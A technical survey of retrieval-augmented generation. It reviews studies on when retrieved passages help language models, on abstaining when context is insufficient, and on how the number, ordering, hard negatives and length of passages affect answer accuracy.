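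A frontier model can gain almost nothing from retrieval. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions for *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* on inertial confinement fusion, in which lasers or other drivers compress a fuel capsule until it ignites. Three language models graded the answers out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without retrieval and 63.9 and 64.5 in two tests with it, which is not a significant improvement. Gemma 4, a smaller open model, rose from 34.7 to 48.5 and 49.4. About half of the questions require a calculation or a derivation, and a passage from the literature may not help much with those if the model already has the right equation.

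Retrieval does not always help small models, however. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026) tested 2024 models on medical questions. On multiple-choice exams, retrieval often lowered the accuracy of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Models with 70 billion or more stayed within one or two points of their scores without passages. Qwen2.5-72B scored 85.6% without passages, more than two points above the best result of any 7-billion-parameter model with passages.

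The opposite holds for short questions about obscure facts. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a test of what models have learned in training, frontier models score almost perfectly once they can use tools such as search, so the test is only useful with tools switched off. The choice of questions explains part of such gaps between scores with and without tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test of 2,104 questions with answers confirmed in Wikipedia, selected because they were difficult for several open models. A model will score lower on a closed-book test like this than on typical user questions, which will make retrieval look more valuable.

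None of these studies tests a frontier model from 2026 on Natural Questions both with and without passages, so they don't show whether the early differences of 8 and 15 points still hold. The newer results do suggest that an average over a whole test set poorly predicts how much retrieval will help a particular group of users.

### Which questions gain

*When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) showed early and clearly that the gain from retrieval depends on how well known the subject is. Its test set, PopQA, has 14,000 questions built from facts in the public database Wikidata. They follow templates for 16 types of fact, such as "Who was the director of [subj]?", where [subj] is replaced by the subject's name. A subject's popularity is the number of monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Ten models answered the questions closed-book and then with one retrieved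 paragraph, and a response counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer.

On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 20 billion parameters answered 16% correctly without retrieved passages, and the much larger GPT-3 (version davinci-003) answered 19%. Size helped mainly with popular subjects. With one retrieved paragraph, a model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on the same questions than GPT-3 did without retrieval. On the most popular subjects, GPT-3 did at least as well without retrieval as with it.

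Mallen and colleagues then compared GPT-3's two answers to each question, using paragraphs from a dense retriever called Contriever:

| Closed-book | With one passage | Share of questions | Passage contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 24% | 83% |
| Wrong | Right | 17% | 88% |
| Right | Wrong | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49% | 11% |

Adding the passage raised accuracy from 34% to 41%, but it changed the result on 27% of the questions. It corrected 17% and made 10% wrong, so the no-degradation rate for this single passage is 90%. Most of the difference is explained by whether the passage contained the correct answer, as the last column shows. It usually did when an answer changed from wrong to right, and usually did not when an answer changed from right to wrong. These are template questions, and the researchers caution that the pattern may not carry over fully to questions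 that people ask naturally.

Newer models have the same weakness with rare subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sampled 600 subjects in three groups by popularity, measured this time by how many statements Wikidata holds about them. GPT-5.4's recall, roughly the share of the known facts about a subject that it produced, was 24% in the least popular group, 29% in the middle and 39% in the most popular. Its precision, the share of what it produced that was correct, stayed between 75% and 79%. The model's main problem with rare subjects was leaving facts out, and retrieval is a good way to supply them.

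In *NanoKnow*, models did better on questions whose answers appeared in their training data than on other questions, even when the prompt contained a passage with the answer. Training on a fact may make it easier for a model to use a passage about it. Another possible explanation is that questions with no answer in a huge collection of web text are harder.

Passages also make a clear difference for questions about recent facts. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. Without passages, the model declined every question. With web pages that contained enough information, it answered 89% correctly. The test set comes with web addresses picked by hand, so an ordinary search would probably do worse.

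Retrieval should help most with questions about private documents, because a model cannot have learned from files that were never in its training data. Without passages, it can only guess or infer an answer from general knowledge. Public test sets may understate this benefit. Ning and colleagues point out that their web collection may overlap with the models' training data, and they advise caution in applying their results to company collections.

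### When the passages do not contain the answer

A search always returns its k best matches, even when none of them is useful. An extractive reader must then fail, but a generative reader can still succeed. RAG correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. This rate is g in the accuracy formula given earlier.

The model may have scored 11.8% because it learned some answers in training, or because a passage held a clue without the answer itself, as Lewis and colleagues suggest. An operator cannot tell from this figure alone whether passages without the answer did any harm, because there is no closed-book score for the same questions.

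The PopQA table does allow that comparison. Multiplying each share by the figure in its last column gives the questions whose passage contained the answer, about 42% of the total. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Closed-book accuracy | Accuracy with the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Passage contains the answer (42% of questions) | 51% | 84% |
| Passage lacks the answer (58% of questions) | 22% | 10% |

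A passage without the answer cut GPT-3's accuracy by about half. If the system had ignored every such passage and used its closed-book answer, its overall accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 48%. This is an upper bound, because a real system has to judge which passages to ignore without knowing the answer. Later systems try to make that judgment for each question.

A model can answer wrongly, fall back on what it learned in training, or abstain. Joren and colleagues measured how often models do each. They call a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question can be drawn from it. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. This test differs from answer recall, which only checks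 whether the passages contain the answer string.

On 115 difficult questions with labels assigned by people, the results were:

| Model | Sufficient: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

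Only 52 of the questions had insufficient passages, so a single question changes a figure in the right-hand column by about two points, and small differences between models are not meaningful. The change from the left column to the right is much too large to be chance; for Claude, wrong answers rose from 3% to 37%.

Whether such a model should answer depends on how harmful an error would be. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c. With insufficient passages, GPT-4o's average score per question is 0.231 − 0.154c, which is positive as long as c is below 1.5. Claude's is 0.096 − 0.365c, which is negative once c exceeds about 0.26. In a medical or legal service, where a wrong answer may do far more harm than a correct one does good, both models would do better to abstain whenever the passages are insufficient.

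The same rule would discard many correct answers on other test sets. On three larger ones, including HotpotQA and FreshQA, the stronger models were right on 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient passages. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, where a guess succeeds half the time, and many were questions the models could answer closed-book. In other cases the passages gave one fact in a chain and the model had learned the next in training. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the series *Married... with Children*. The passages list the film's actresses but not their roles in the series. Some apparent successes were labelling errors. A language model labelled these larger sets, and its labels matched people's on 93% of the 115 questions.

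Joren and colleagues also found that models abstain less once they have passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. They suggest that the presence of any context makes a model more confident. Part of the fall is desirable, though, because many of the passages did contain the answer. The full breakdown for the smaller Mistral 7B helps to separate the two effects:

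| Test set | Passages | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | None | 6.6% | 29.8% | 63.6% |
| MuSiQue | Retrieved | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| HotpotQA | None | 32.0% | 7.6% | 60.4% |
| HotpotQA | Retrieved | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |

On MuSiQue, where each question chains together two to four simpler ones, the rise in correct answers came mostly with a fall in abstentions, and wrong answers hardly fell. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell by 16 points and abstentions rose slightly. Abstentions therefore do not always fall, and a fall is not in itself a sign of harm, so an evaluation has to report the rates of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

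The prompt also has a large effect on these rates. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three models on 100 questions without the context needed to answer them. With an ordinary prompt, none ever abstained. When the prompt told them to abstain if evidence was missing, GPT-4o did so on all 100 questions and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 62. Abstention rates from studies with different prompts are therefore barely comparable.

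Newer models do not reliably abstain more often than older ones. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed necessary information from clinical questions and offered "insufficient information" as an answer option. GPT-5 chose it in 19% of cases and GPT-4o in 38%. The experiment did not involve retrieval, but a model faces a similar situation when a search misses the key passage. The opposite fault, refusing questions that the passages do answer, is also common. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 was notably good at abstaining when it should, but it refused 26% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

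Training a model to abstain can have the opposite effect. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 examples after replacing a fifth of the answers with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, the resulting models abstained on only 1% to 2% of questions, down from 11.8% before fine-tuning. A separate check worked better. It combined a second model's label for whether the passages were sufficient with the answering model's estimate of its own confidence, and withheld answers that scored too low. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions answered by at most 2% to 10%, depending on the model and the test set.

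A sufficiency check cannot detect a false passage. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one. The altered passage can still be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supports a plausible answer. Instructing small models to abstain did not solve the problem. Two of the five methods tested also generate a closed-book answer and compare it with the answer from the passages. A disagreement can reveal the substitution, but only if the model learned the correct fact in training, which is least likely for the rare subjects where retrieval is most useful.

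## Raising the number of passages from one to a hundred

The best number of passages has ranged from 3 to 100 across published reader models, and some were still improving at the largest number tested. Among older, specially trained readers, much of this variation comes from how they combine passages. For general-purpose models, the task, prompt and scoring method also affect how performance changes as passages are added.

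### Readers that copy a span

The accuracy of most early extractive readers peaked at about 10 to 20 passages, according to Izacard and Grave, who cite two 2019 studies of BERT readers. It fell with more passages, even though a longer list can only raise recall.

Yang and Seo (2020), in *Is Retriever Merely an Approximator of Reader?*, sampled 1,000 test questions from Natural Questions and gave Karpukhin and colleagues' reader between 1 and 2,000 passages for each. Exact match peaked at 30 passages and then declined steadily.

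The decline surprised them because the reader processes the question and the passage together and can detect relationships that the retriever's dot product misses. If the retriever only saved time, the reader should be able to reject the extra passages, and a longer list would do no harm. The decline suggests that the retriever also filters out passages that the reader would wrongly select.

Adding passages can lower accuracy because the reader has to score the right passage above every wrong one. Suppose each wrong passage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of scoring higher than the right one. With 29 wrong passages, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²⁹, or about 3%. With 1,999, it is 86%. The actual decline is slower, because passages far down the list are usually less likely to be mistaken for the right one than those near the top.

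Yang and Seo then retrained the reader to test whether its training was the cause. The original training combined one passage containing the answer with 23 that did not. When the 23 were drawn at random from Wikipedia, the peak moved down to k = 5, presumably because the reader had not been trained to reject passages that look relevant. When they came from the retriever's top results, the peak was at 30, and with 67 such passages it was at 40. Yang and Seo treat the last two peaks as similar, which is reasonable for a test of 1,000 questions. Nearly tripling the number of passages without the answer in training therefore did little to help the reader handle long lists.

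Some extractive readers do gain from more than 30 passages, as the Natural Questions results of Cheng and colleagues showed earlier. They also ran the comparison on TriviaQA and with a generative reader based on Fusion-in-Decoder:

| | 20 passages | 100 passages | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: recall | 78.4 | 85.4 | 7.0 |
| Extractive reader, EM | 49.8 | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| Generative reader, EM | 49.3 | 52.3 | 3.0 |
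| TriviaQA: recall | 79.9 | 84.4 | 4.5 |
| Extractive reader, EM | 67.1 | 68.9 | 1.8 |
| Generative reader, EM | 65.4 | 68.6 | 3.2 |

This extractive reader scores each answer by adding up the probabilities of all spans with the same text, across all the passages. If six passages mention the Irish Sea, all six add to that answer's score, while a hard negative adds only to the score of its own wrong answer. Extra passages therefore add support for the right answer as well as competing wrong answers.

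Cheng and colleagues conclude that their extractive reader could use only half of the retriever's improvement, because recall on Natural Questions rose by 9% in relative terms and exact match by only 4%. In percentage points, recall rose by 7.0 and the extractive reader's exact match by 2.0, which is 29% of the gain in recall. For the generative reader, the share was 43%. On TriviaQA, the shares were 40% for the extractive reader and 71% for the generative reader.

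The paper attributes the generative reader's advantage to its ability to combine all the passages, but some of the advantage may come from a difference in training. The generative reader was trained with 100 passages per question and the extractive reader with 16. When both were tested with 100, the extractive reader therefore had about six times as many passages as in training, while the generative reader had the same number.

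### Readers that combine passages

When Izacard and Grave raised the number of retrieved passages from 10 to 100, the 220-million-parameter version of Fusion-in-Decoder gained 3.5 points on Natural Questions and 6 points on TriviaQA, or about 1.1 and 1.8 points per doubling. Because the decoder processes all the passages together, it can give weight to several that agree and little to the rest, rather than relying on one.

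Izacard and Grave take the gains as evidence that such models combine information well. Higher recall must account for some of the improvement, but it does not easily explain why the gain was larger on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. In Cheng and colleagues' results, recall rose less on TriviaQA, yet the generative reader improved slightly more. Extra passages may help on TriviaQA by confirming an answer that earlier passages already contained. Trivia questions often contain several clues, and different passages can match different ones.

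Each point on the Fusion-in-Decoder curve comes from a separate model, trained and tested with the same number of passages. The curve can help a developer choose that number before training. An operator who changes the number of passages given to an already trained reader will see a different curve, because the number used in training stays fixed.

*FiE* (Kedia, Zaidi and Lee, 2022) showed that an extractive reader can also keep improving as the number of passages rises to 100. Its reader, Fusion-in-Encoder, adds ten "global" tokens to the input. In each layer, the global tokens attend to every token of every passage, and each passage's tokens attend to one another and to the global tokens. Information can therefore pass from one passage to another in two steps, through the global tokens. The global tokens add only about 10% to the computation. The reader also computes a single probability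 distribution over the spans from all the passages and adds up the probabilities of identical answers.

With 110 million parameters, it scored 49.1 on Natural Questions with 10 passages and 54.9 with 100. Accuracy was still rising at the largest count, and Kedia and colleagues stopped there partly because of memory limits. They also removed each of the two changes in turn, with 100 passages per question:

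| Version | EM |
|---|---|
| Neither change | 45.7 |
| Single probability distribution only | 48.0 |
| Global tokens only | 48.9 |
| Both | 54.9 |

The changes add 2.3 and 3.2 points separately, and 9.2 together. Letting passages exchange information seems to help much more when the reader also scores their answers on a common scale. The comparison covers only one passage count, so it does not show how much either change contributes to the rise from 10 to 100 passages. The reader also had a newer retriever and a stronger base model than the BERT readers of 2019. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that copying spans itself caused the early peaks, which are better explained by judging each passage in isolation.

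Kedia and colleagues also tried joining ten passages into one text, which scored 41.6, compared with 49.1 for their method. They suspect the score was lower because the base model was originally limited to 512 tokens. Ten passages came to about 1,500 tokens, so the model had to learn the later positions from scratch. Current models accept far longer inputs, so this result is weak evidence about how they handle passages in a prompt.

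### Eleven general-purpose models

Cao and colleagues tested models that receive all their passages in the prompt. The eleven models were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, three sizes of Qwen3 (4, 8 and 32 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. All date from 2024 or 2025, and the curves of newer models may differ. The test had 1,891 items:

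| Source | Items | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 500 | Short answers to Google queries |
| HotpotQA | 500 | Short answers that combine facts |
| MS MARCO | 500 | Short answers to Bing queries |
| WixQA | 200 | Long answers to customer-support questions |
| SciFact-Open | 191 | Judging whether research supports a claim |

Each model answered every item without passages and then with 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100. The passages came from two retrievers, BM25 and the dense retriever BGE, and were presented in three orders: the retriever's order, its reverse, and the order chosen by a reranker. Each model therefore answered each item 36 times with passages, which makes about 750,000 answers in all, not counting any variations in the prompt.

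Averaged over the five sources, every model scored above 75% on all three of the study's robustness measures. Two of these are the no-degradation rate and retrieval size robustness, defined earlier. The third, **retrieval order robustness** (ROR), measures how little the score changes when the same passages come in a different order:

$$\text{ROR}=\frac{1}{|Q|\,|K|}\sum_{q\in Q}\sum_{k\in K}\left(1-2\sigma_{q,k}\right)$$

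Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores for question q at count k over the three orders. If the model answers correctly in two orders and wrongly in the third, σ is 0.47 and the question contributes only 0.06. With right-or-wrong scoring, an order robustness of 75% therefore means the order changes the result in about 27% of cases.

Cao and colleagues call this robustness surprisingly good, because earlier studies with artificially misleading passages had found models easy to distract. The GPT models were the most robust overall. GPT-5 usually did best on short answers, although GPT-5 mini did better on MS MARCO.

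A size robustness of 75% is not close to perfect and still allows many answers to change with the number of passages. A model that answered correctly 70% of the time, at random and independently at each of the six counts, would score about 73%, because a result only fails when it is wrong after an earlier success. Real answers are far less random, since a model tends to get the same easy questions right every time.

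Retrieval size robustness was much lower, about 47%, on WixQA, where the answers are long. Cao and colleagues scored these answers with ROUGE-2 recall, the share of two-word sequences in the reference answer that also appear in the model's. As a check, they had three language models count how many of the reference answer's facts each response covered for 50 of the questions, and size robustness was again about 47%. They think that long answers vary a great deal anyway, and that a large number of passages adds to the variation.

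The scoring accounts for some of the gap. A short answer is marked right or wrong, so most comparisons between counts end in a tie, and ties pass the test. For a long answer, even a drop from 0.41 at one count to 0.40 at the next is a failure. If the six scores for a question came in random order without ties, the second would be the best so far half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on, and size robustness would average 29%. The models' 47% is clearly better than random, but comparing it directly with the figures for short answers exaggerates the difference. The quality of long answers is unstable as k changes, but this doesn't mean that it declines steadily.

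**Reasoning.** Most of these models can write out reasoning before they answer. When Cao and colleagues turned this off or reduced it to the minimum, the Qwen and GPT models lost more accuracy and robustness than the other families. A loss was expected on HotpotQA's multi-step questions, but robustness also fell substantially on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, where a single passage is usually enough. Cao and colleagues worry that these models have come to depend on reasoning even for simple questions. Reasoning may help by letting a model go back over the passages and compare candidate answers before choosing one. An operator who turns reasoning off to save time should measure the effect of k again.

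Prompts that showed models their own closed-book answers along with the passages made the models slightly more robust, probably because those answers anchored the final ones. These prompts also made models less likely to use the passages. The best accuracy across the six passage counts fell for every model outside the Claude family.

Claude models were more accurate and more robust when a search-tool call returned the passages than when the user's message contained them. GPT and Qwen models did worse when they could choose whether to call the tool. GPT-5 called it only 33% of the time and Qwen3-4B 87%, compared with more than 99% for Claude and Gemini models. With this choice, GPT-5 may answer two-thirds of the questions without any passages, even if the operator sets k to 50.

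Cao and colleagues estimated how accurate the models would be if no answer ever got worse as the number of passages, k, grew. GPT-5 would gain 8 percentage points and Qwen3-4B 15, which would bring the small model close to GPT-5. They kept the best answer to each question across all passage counts up to k and all three passage orders. At k = 100, this means using the correct answer to choose the best of 18 attempts. The gains therefore come from picking the best order and from lucky guesses as well as from avoiding declines, so they are an upper limit on what better handling of the passage count could achieve. They do show that many of a model's errors at a given count are on questions it can answer with a different number or order of passages.

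### Studies in which a few passages were enough

Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) found in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* that accuracy levelled off at ten passages. They built CompactDS, a collection of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers and other sources, and split it into 256-word passages. Their main model for answering questions was Llama 3.1 8B, also one of Cao and colleagues' eleven models. The questions came from five tests: MMLU and the harder MMLU Pro, which cover many academic subjects; AGI Eval, based on exams such as the SAT; GPQA, on graduate-level science; and MATH, a set of competition problems.

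| Test | k = 0 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 39.8 | 49.1 | 53.1 |
| AGI Eval | 56.2 | 60.2 | 58.9 |
| MATH | 46.9 | 55.1 | 55.9 |
| Average of all five | 48.3 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

The first three passages brought 5.8 of the 6.8 points gained on average. Of the three tests listed separately, only MMLU Pro improved clearly from 3 to 10 passages. The changes on AGI Eval and MATH were smaller than their standard errors, which are a little under 2 points by Wang's rule of thumb.

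Scores on GPQA and MATH fell sharply beyond ten passages because the model began to return blank outputs. On these two tests it had to write out its reasoning, while on the others it only had to pick an option. Blank outputs don't show whether the model could find the right information among the passages, so it helps to count them before concluding from a similar fall that the extra passages misled the model. Placing the most relevant passages at the beginning and end of a 100-passage prompt did not help.

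Although accuracy levelled off at ten passages, the top 100 often contained helpful text that neither the ranking nor the reader fully used. Lyu and colleagues took the top 100 passages for each question and picked the three that most increased the model's probability of giving the correct answer. On MMLU, MMLU Pro and AGI Eval, this raised average accuracy to 71.2%, compared with 63.0% for the best results with ordinary retrieval and 55.0% without passages. It was also slightly above the 70.1% that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored without passages. No real system can select passages this way, since the method needs the correct answer, and some passages may have raised the probability for poor reasons.

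In a separate experiment with Google Search, the average score was 51.3% with either 3 or 10 excerpts of up to 512 words. All the excerpts for a question came from at most ten documents, so the later ones may have added little new information.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generation-Augmented Generation*, report even earlier peaks on two small specialist collections. One consists of 986 papers on catalytic materials and the other of 813 papers on adjuvants, substances that strengthen the immune response to a vaccine. The reader was Qwen3-8B. A retriever found 30 candidate passages, and a reranker chose the best of them. The scores below are BERTScores, which measure how similar an answer's wording is to the reference answer by comparing word vectors:

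| k | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57.50 | 60.22 | 61.14 | 60.38 | 60.31 | 60.70 |
| Adjuvants | 53.58 | 60.01 | 60.63 | 60.78 | 60.48 | 60.59 |

The scores are highest with 3 passages for materials and 5 for adjuvants, and a second similarity measure peaks at the same counts. The decline after these peaks is very small. From 3 passages to 9, the scores stay within 0.9 points on materials and 0.3 on adjuvants, and the materials score rises again at 9. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to distracting passages that compete for the model's attention, but the model generated its answers with some randomness, so another run could move the peaks. The figures do show that the first passage brought most of the gain and that going beyond three changed little.

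Two features of this system would favour a small number of passages. The reranker moves the best evidence to the top, so later passages add less. Li and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning, and Cao and colleagues found that turning reasoning off makes Qwen models less robust.

### Comparing the peaks

| Reader | Questions | Retriever | Counts tested | Best count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
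| Early extractive readers | Open-domain questions | Various | Various | About 10 to 20 |
| Karpukhin and colleagues' extractive reader | Natural Questions | Dense | 1 to 2,000 | 30 (5 or 40 with other training) |
| UnitedQA, extractive and generative | Natural Questions, TriviaQA | Dense, with BM25 added for TriviaQA | 20 and 100 | 100 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder | Natural Questions, TriviaQA | Dense | Up to 100 | 100, still rising |
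| Fusion-in-Encoder | Natural Questions | Dense | Up to 100 | 100, still rising |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Five academic tests | Dense, in two stages | Up to 100 | Level from 10; GPQA and MATH then fall |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | Materials; adjuvants | ColBERTv2 with reranker | 1 to 9 | 3; 5 |
| Eleven general-purpose models | Short answers, claims, long answers | BM25; BGE | 5 to 100 | No single best count; over 75% of results match or beat all smaller counts |

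Among the specially trained readers, those that pool evidence from many passages keep improving as passages are added, while those that pick one passage peak early. This pattern cannot explain the differences in the last three rows, where all the models read their passages together in one prompt. The model alone does not explain them either, because Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B are both among the eleven models Cao and colleagues tested, and each also appears in a study that found an early plateau.

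The results for these two models are compatible. If accuracy levels off at ten passages, most answers at 50 or 100 passages are as good as before, so size robustness, which measures whether extra passages do harm, is high. The exception is the fall on GPQA and MATH, which came from blank outputs.

Passage length also distorts the comparison. Ten of Lyu and colleagues' passages contain 2,560 words, about as many as 26 of the 100-word passages common in the older studies. Llama's plateau, measured in words, is therefore close to the 30-passage peak of Karpukhin and colleagues' reader. Li and colleagues' passages were much shorter. Five added about 670 tokens to the prompt, so their largest test, with nine passages, probably added about 1,200.

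When the best count is also the largest one tested, the true peak may be at a higher count. When only two counts were tested, as with UnitedQA, the peak could also lie between them. A single best count also does not show the shape of the curve. Qwen3-8B scores less than a point lower with 9 passages than with 3, while Llama can fail to give any answer on GPQA and MATH when it receives too many passages. No two studies in the table differ in only one respect, so the table cannot show how far a better retriever or a different type of question would move the peak of a given reader.

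A system whose accuracy peaks with fewer passages can still outscore one that peaks with more. Fusion-in-Encoder scored 49.1 on the Natural Questions test set with 10 passages, slightly more than the 48.2 that the base version of Fusion-in-Decoder reached with 100.

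## Why more passages can make answers worse, and how to find the cause

Going from 5 passages to 50 adds hard negatives that compete with the gold passage, lengthens the input, changes the gold passage's position relative to the question, and increases the number of separate documents. All four change together as k grows, so a plot of accuracy against k cannot separate their effects. Controlled experiments have varied one while holding most of the others fixed. None used a reader released after early 2025, and Cao and colleagues found newer models such as GPT-5 fairly robust to extra passages. The effects may therefore be smaller today, but an operator can repeat the experiments on any reader.

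### Hard negatives that compete with the gold passage

A hard negative often contains a wrong answer of the right type. *The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of Napoleon's horse and a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse. If the prompt also contains the correct passage, the model must work out which colour belongs to Napoleon's horse.

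*Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such passages do harm beyond the length they add. The questions came from SQuAD, where each answer is a span of text in a passage. Each prompt in the main test had 20 excerpts of 50 words, only one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were BM25's top-ranked excerpts for the question. The control version kept 4 of these and replaced the other 15 with low-ranked excerpts from the same collection. Both versions were about 1,500 tokens long, so any difference in results must come from the content of the excerpts.

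| Reader and score | Gold only | 19 hard negatives | 4 hard, 15 low-ranked | Loss | Recovered by the swap | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, EM | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 28.0 | 6.0 | 21% |
| Phi-2, F1 | 0.704 | 0.459 | 0.516 | 0.245 | 0.057 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, EM | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 | 29.5 | 4.5 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, F1 | 0.683 | 0.387 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.068 | 23% |

The swap recovered about a fifth of the loss, but length didn't necessarily cause all the rest. Four strong negatives remained in the control prompts, and Cuconasu and colleagues found that a single one cut Llama 2's accuracy from 56% to 43%. The low-ranked excerpts may also have distracted the readers a little, and the gold excerpt, which stood alone in the baseline, was now in a random position among 20. Replacing all 19 negatives would give a better estimate of how much harm the strong negatives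 do.

The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Phi-2's gain in exact match runs from 1.0 to 11.0 points, or 4% to 39% of the loss. Qwen's runs from −0.5 to 9.5, which includes zero, although its gains in F1 and containment were clearer. Exact match also overstates how often the readers failed. With 19 hard negatives, 70% of Phi-2's outputs contained an accepted answer, but only 24.5% matched one exactly.

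Excerpt length made a large difference. With 80-word excerpts, Qwen scored 31.0 in exact match on the gold excerpt alone and 29.5 with 19 hard negatives. The swap recovered none of this 1.5-point loss, and F1 rose by just 0.020. The 50-word gold excerpts were centred on the answer with little text around it, which made the gold-only baseline easier. Longer excerpts may also contain enough context to show which one answers the question. With 19 hard negatives, Qwen did better on 80-word excerpts than on 50-word ones, even though the prompt was longer, so prompt length alone is a poor explanation for the losses in the table.

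For Qwen only, Repantis and colleagues also increased the number of negatives to 79, using 80-word excerpts. Exact match fell gradually from 31.0 to 24.0 with BM25's negatives and to 23.0 with a dense retriever's. F1 fell from 0.575 to 0.411 and 0.405, respectively. Qwen kept more than 70% of its gold-only performance on both scores. Both readers are small (Phi-2 has 2.7 billion parameters and Qwen has 1.5 billion), and Repantis and colleagues present them as a simple test bed, not as typical of deployed systems.

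Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, found the same kind of competition with larger readers, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. They mixed one gold passage with a growing number of passages that lacked the answer string. These negatives came from e5 (a strong dense retriever), the weaker Contriever, BM25 or random sampling. Accuracy generally fell as the number of negatives grew, and those from e5 reduced it more than those from BM25 or random sampling. Gemini stayed accurate with random passages but not with hard negatives. Prompts with the same number of passages were similar in length, so length cannot explain the difference between retrievers.

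With a stronger retriever, accuracy can therefore start to fall after fewer passages. On Natural Questions, the top 40 passages included a relevant one for 90% of questions with e5 and 73% with BM25. As more passages were added, accuracy with e5 rose and then dropped sharply or levelled off for all four readers tested, while accuracy with BM25 mostly kept rising or fell slightly. Some of this difference would appear even if all negatives were equally harmful, because BM25 more often ranks the answer lower in its list. The test with a fixed gold passage shows that the type of negative also matters.

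Filtering by answer string can misclassify useful passages as negatives. Jin and colleagues show the top five passages for the question "The south west wind blows across Nigeria between?", whose accepted answer is "Till September". One passage retrieved by e5 states that this wind arrives in the south of the country in February and reaches the north in June. A reader that answered "February and June" from that passage would be marked wrong, though the fault may lie in the question. Such cases probably account for some of the harm attributed to hard negatives, and for more of it with a strong retriever, which finds more passages on the exact subject.

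Hard negatives are common in ordinary search results. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how distracting a passage p is for a question q by giving a model only that passage and asking it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer was missing:

$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\,|\,q,p)$$

A passage without the answer counts as a hard distractor if this value is above 0.8, meaning the model is very likely to answer from it anyway. On average over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, the top ten results included at least one hard distractor for 51% of questions with BM25, 63% with the dense retriever BGE, and 66% with BGE and a reranker. BGE still led to more correct answers than BM25. With the top five passages in ranked order, Qwen2.5 7B answered 68.0% of questions correctly using BGE and 51.2% using BM25.

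### Input length

To isolate length, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems and put filler between the necessary information and the question. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems from the academic test MMLU word for word in a prompt of 30,000 tokens. Its accuracy on them nevertheless fell by 24.2%. The essays might have distracted it, so the researchers also used blank space, and then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it at all. These are the MMLU scores with masking:

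| Masked tokens | 0 | 3,750 | 7,500 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 | 51.5 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 41.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.8 | 49.1 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 42.0 |

Masking leaves the model with the same text as the short prompt and changes only the distance between the information and the question, as recorded in the position the model assigns to each token. Du and colleagues link the losses to uneven coverage of positions in training. Distance doesn't explain all of the loss, because scores also fell when they put the blank space first and kept the information next to the question. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

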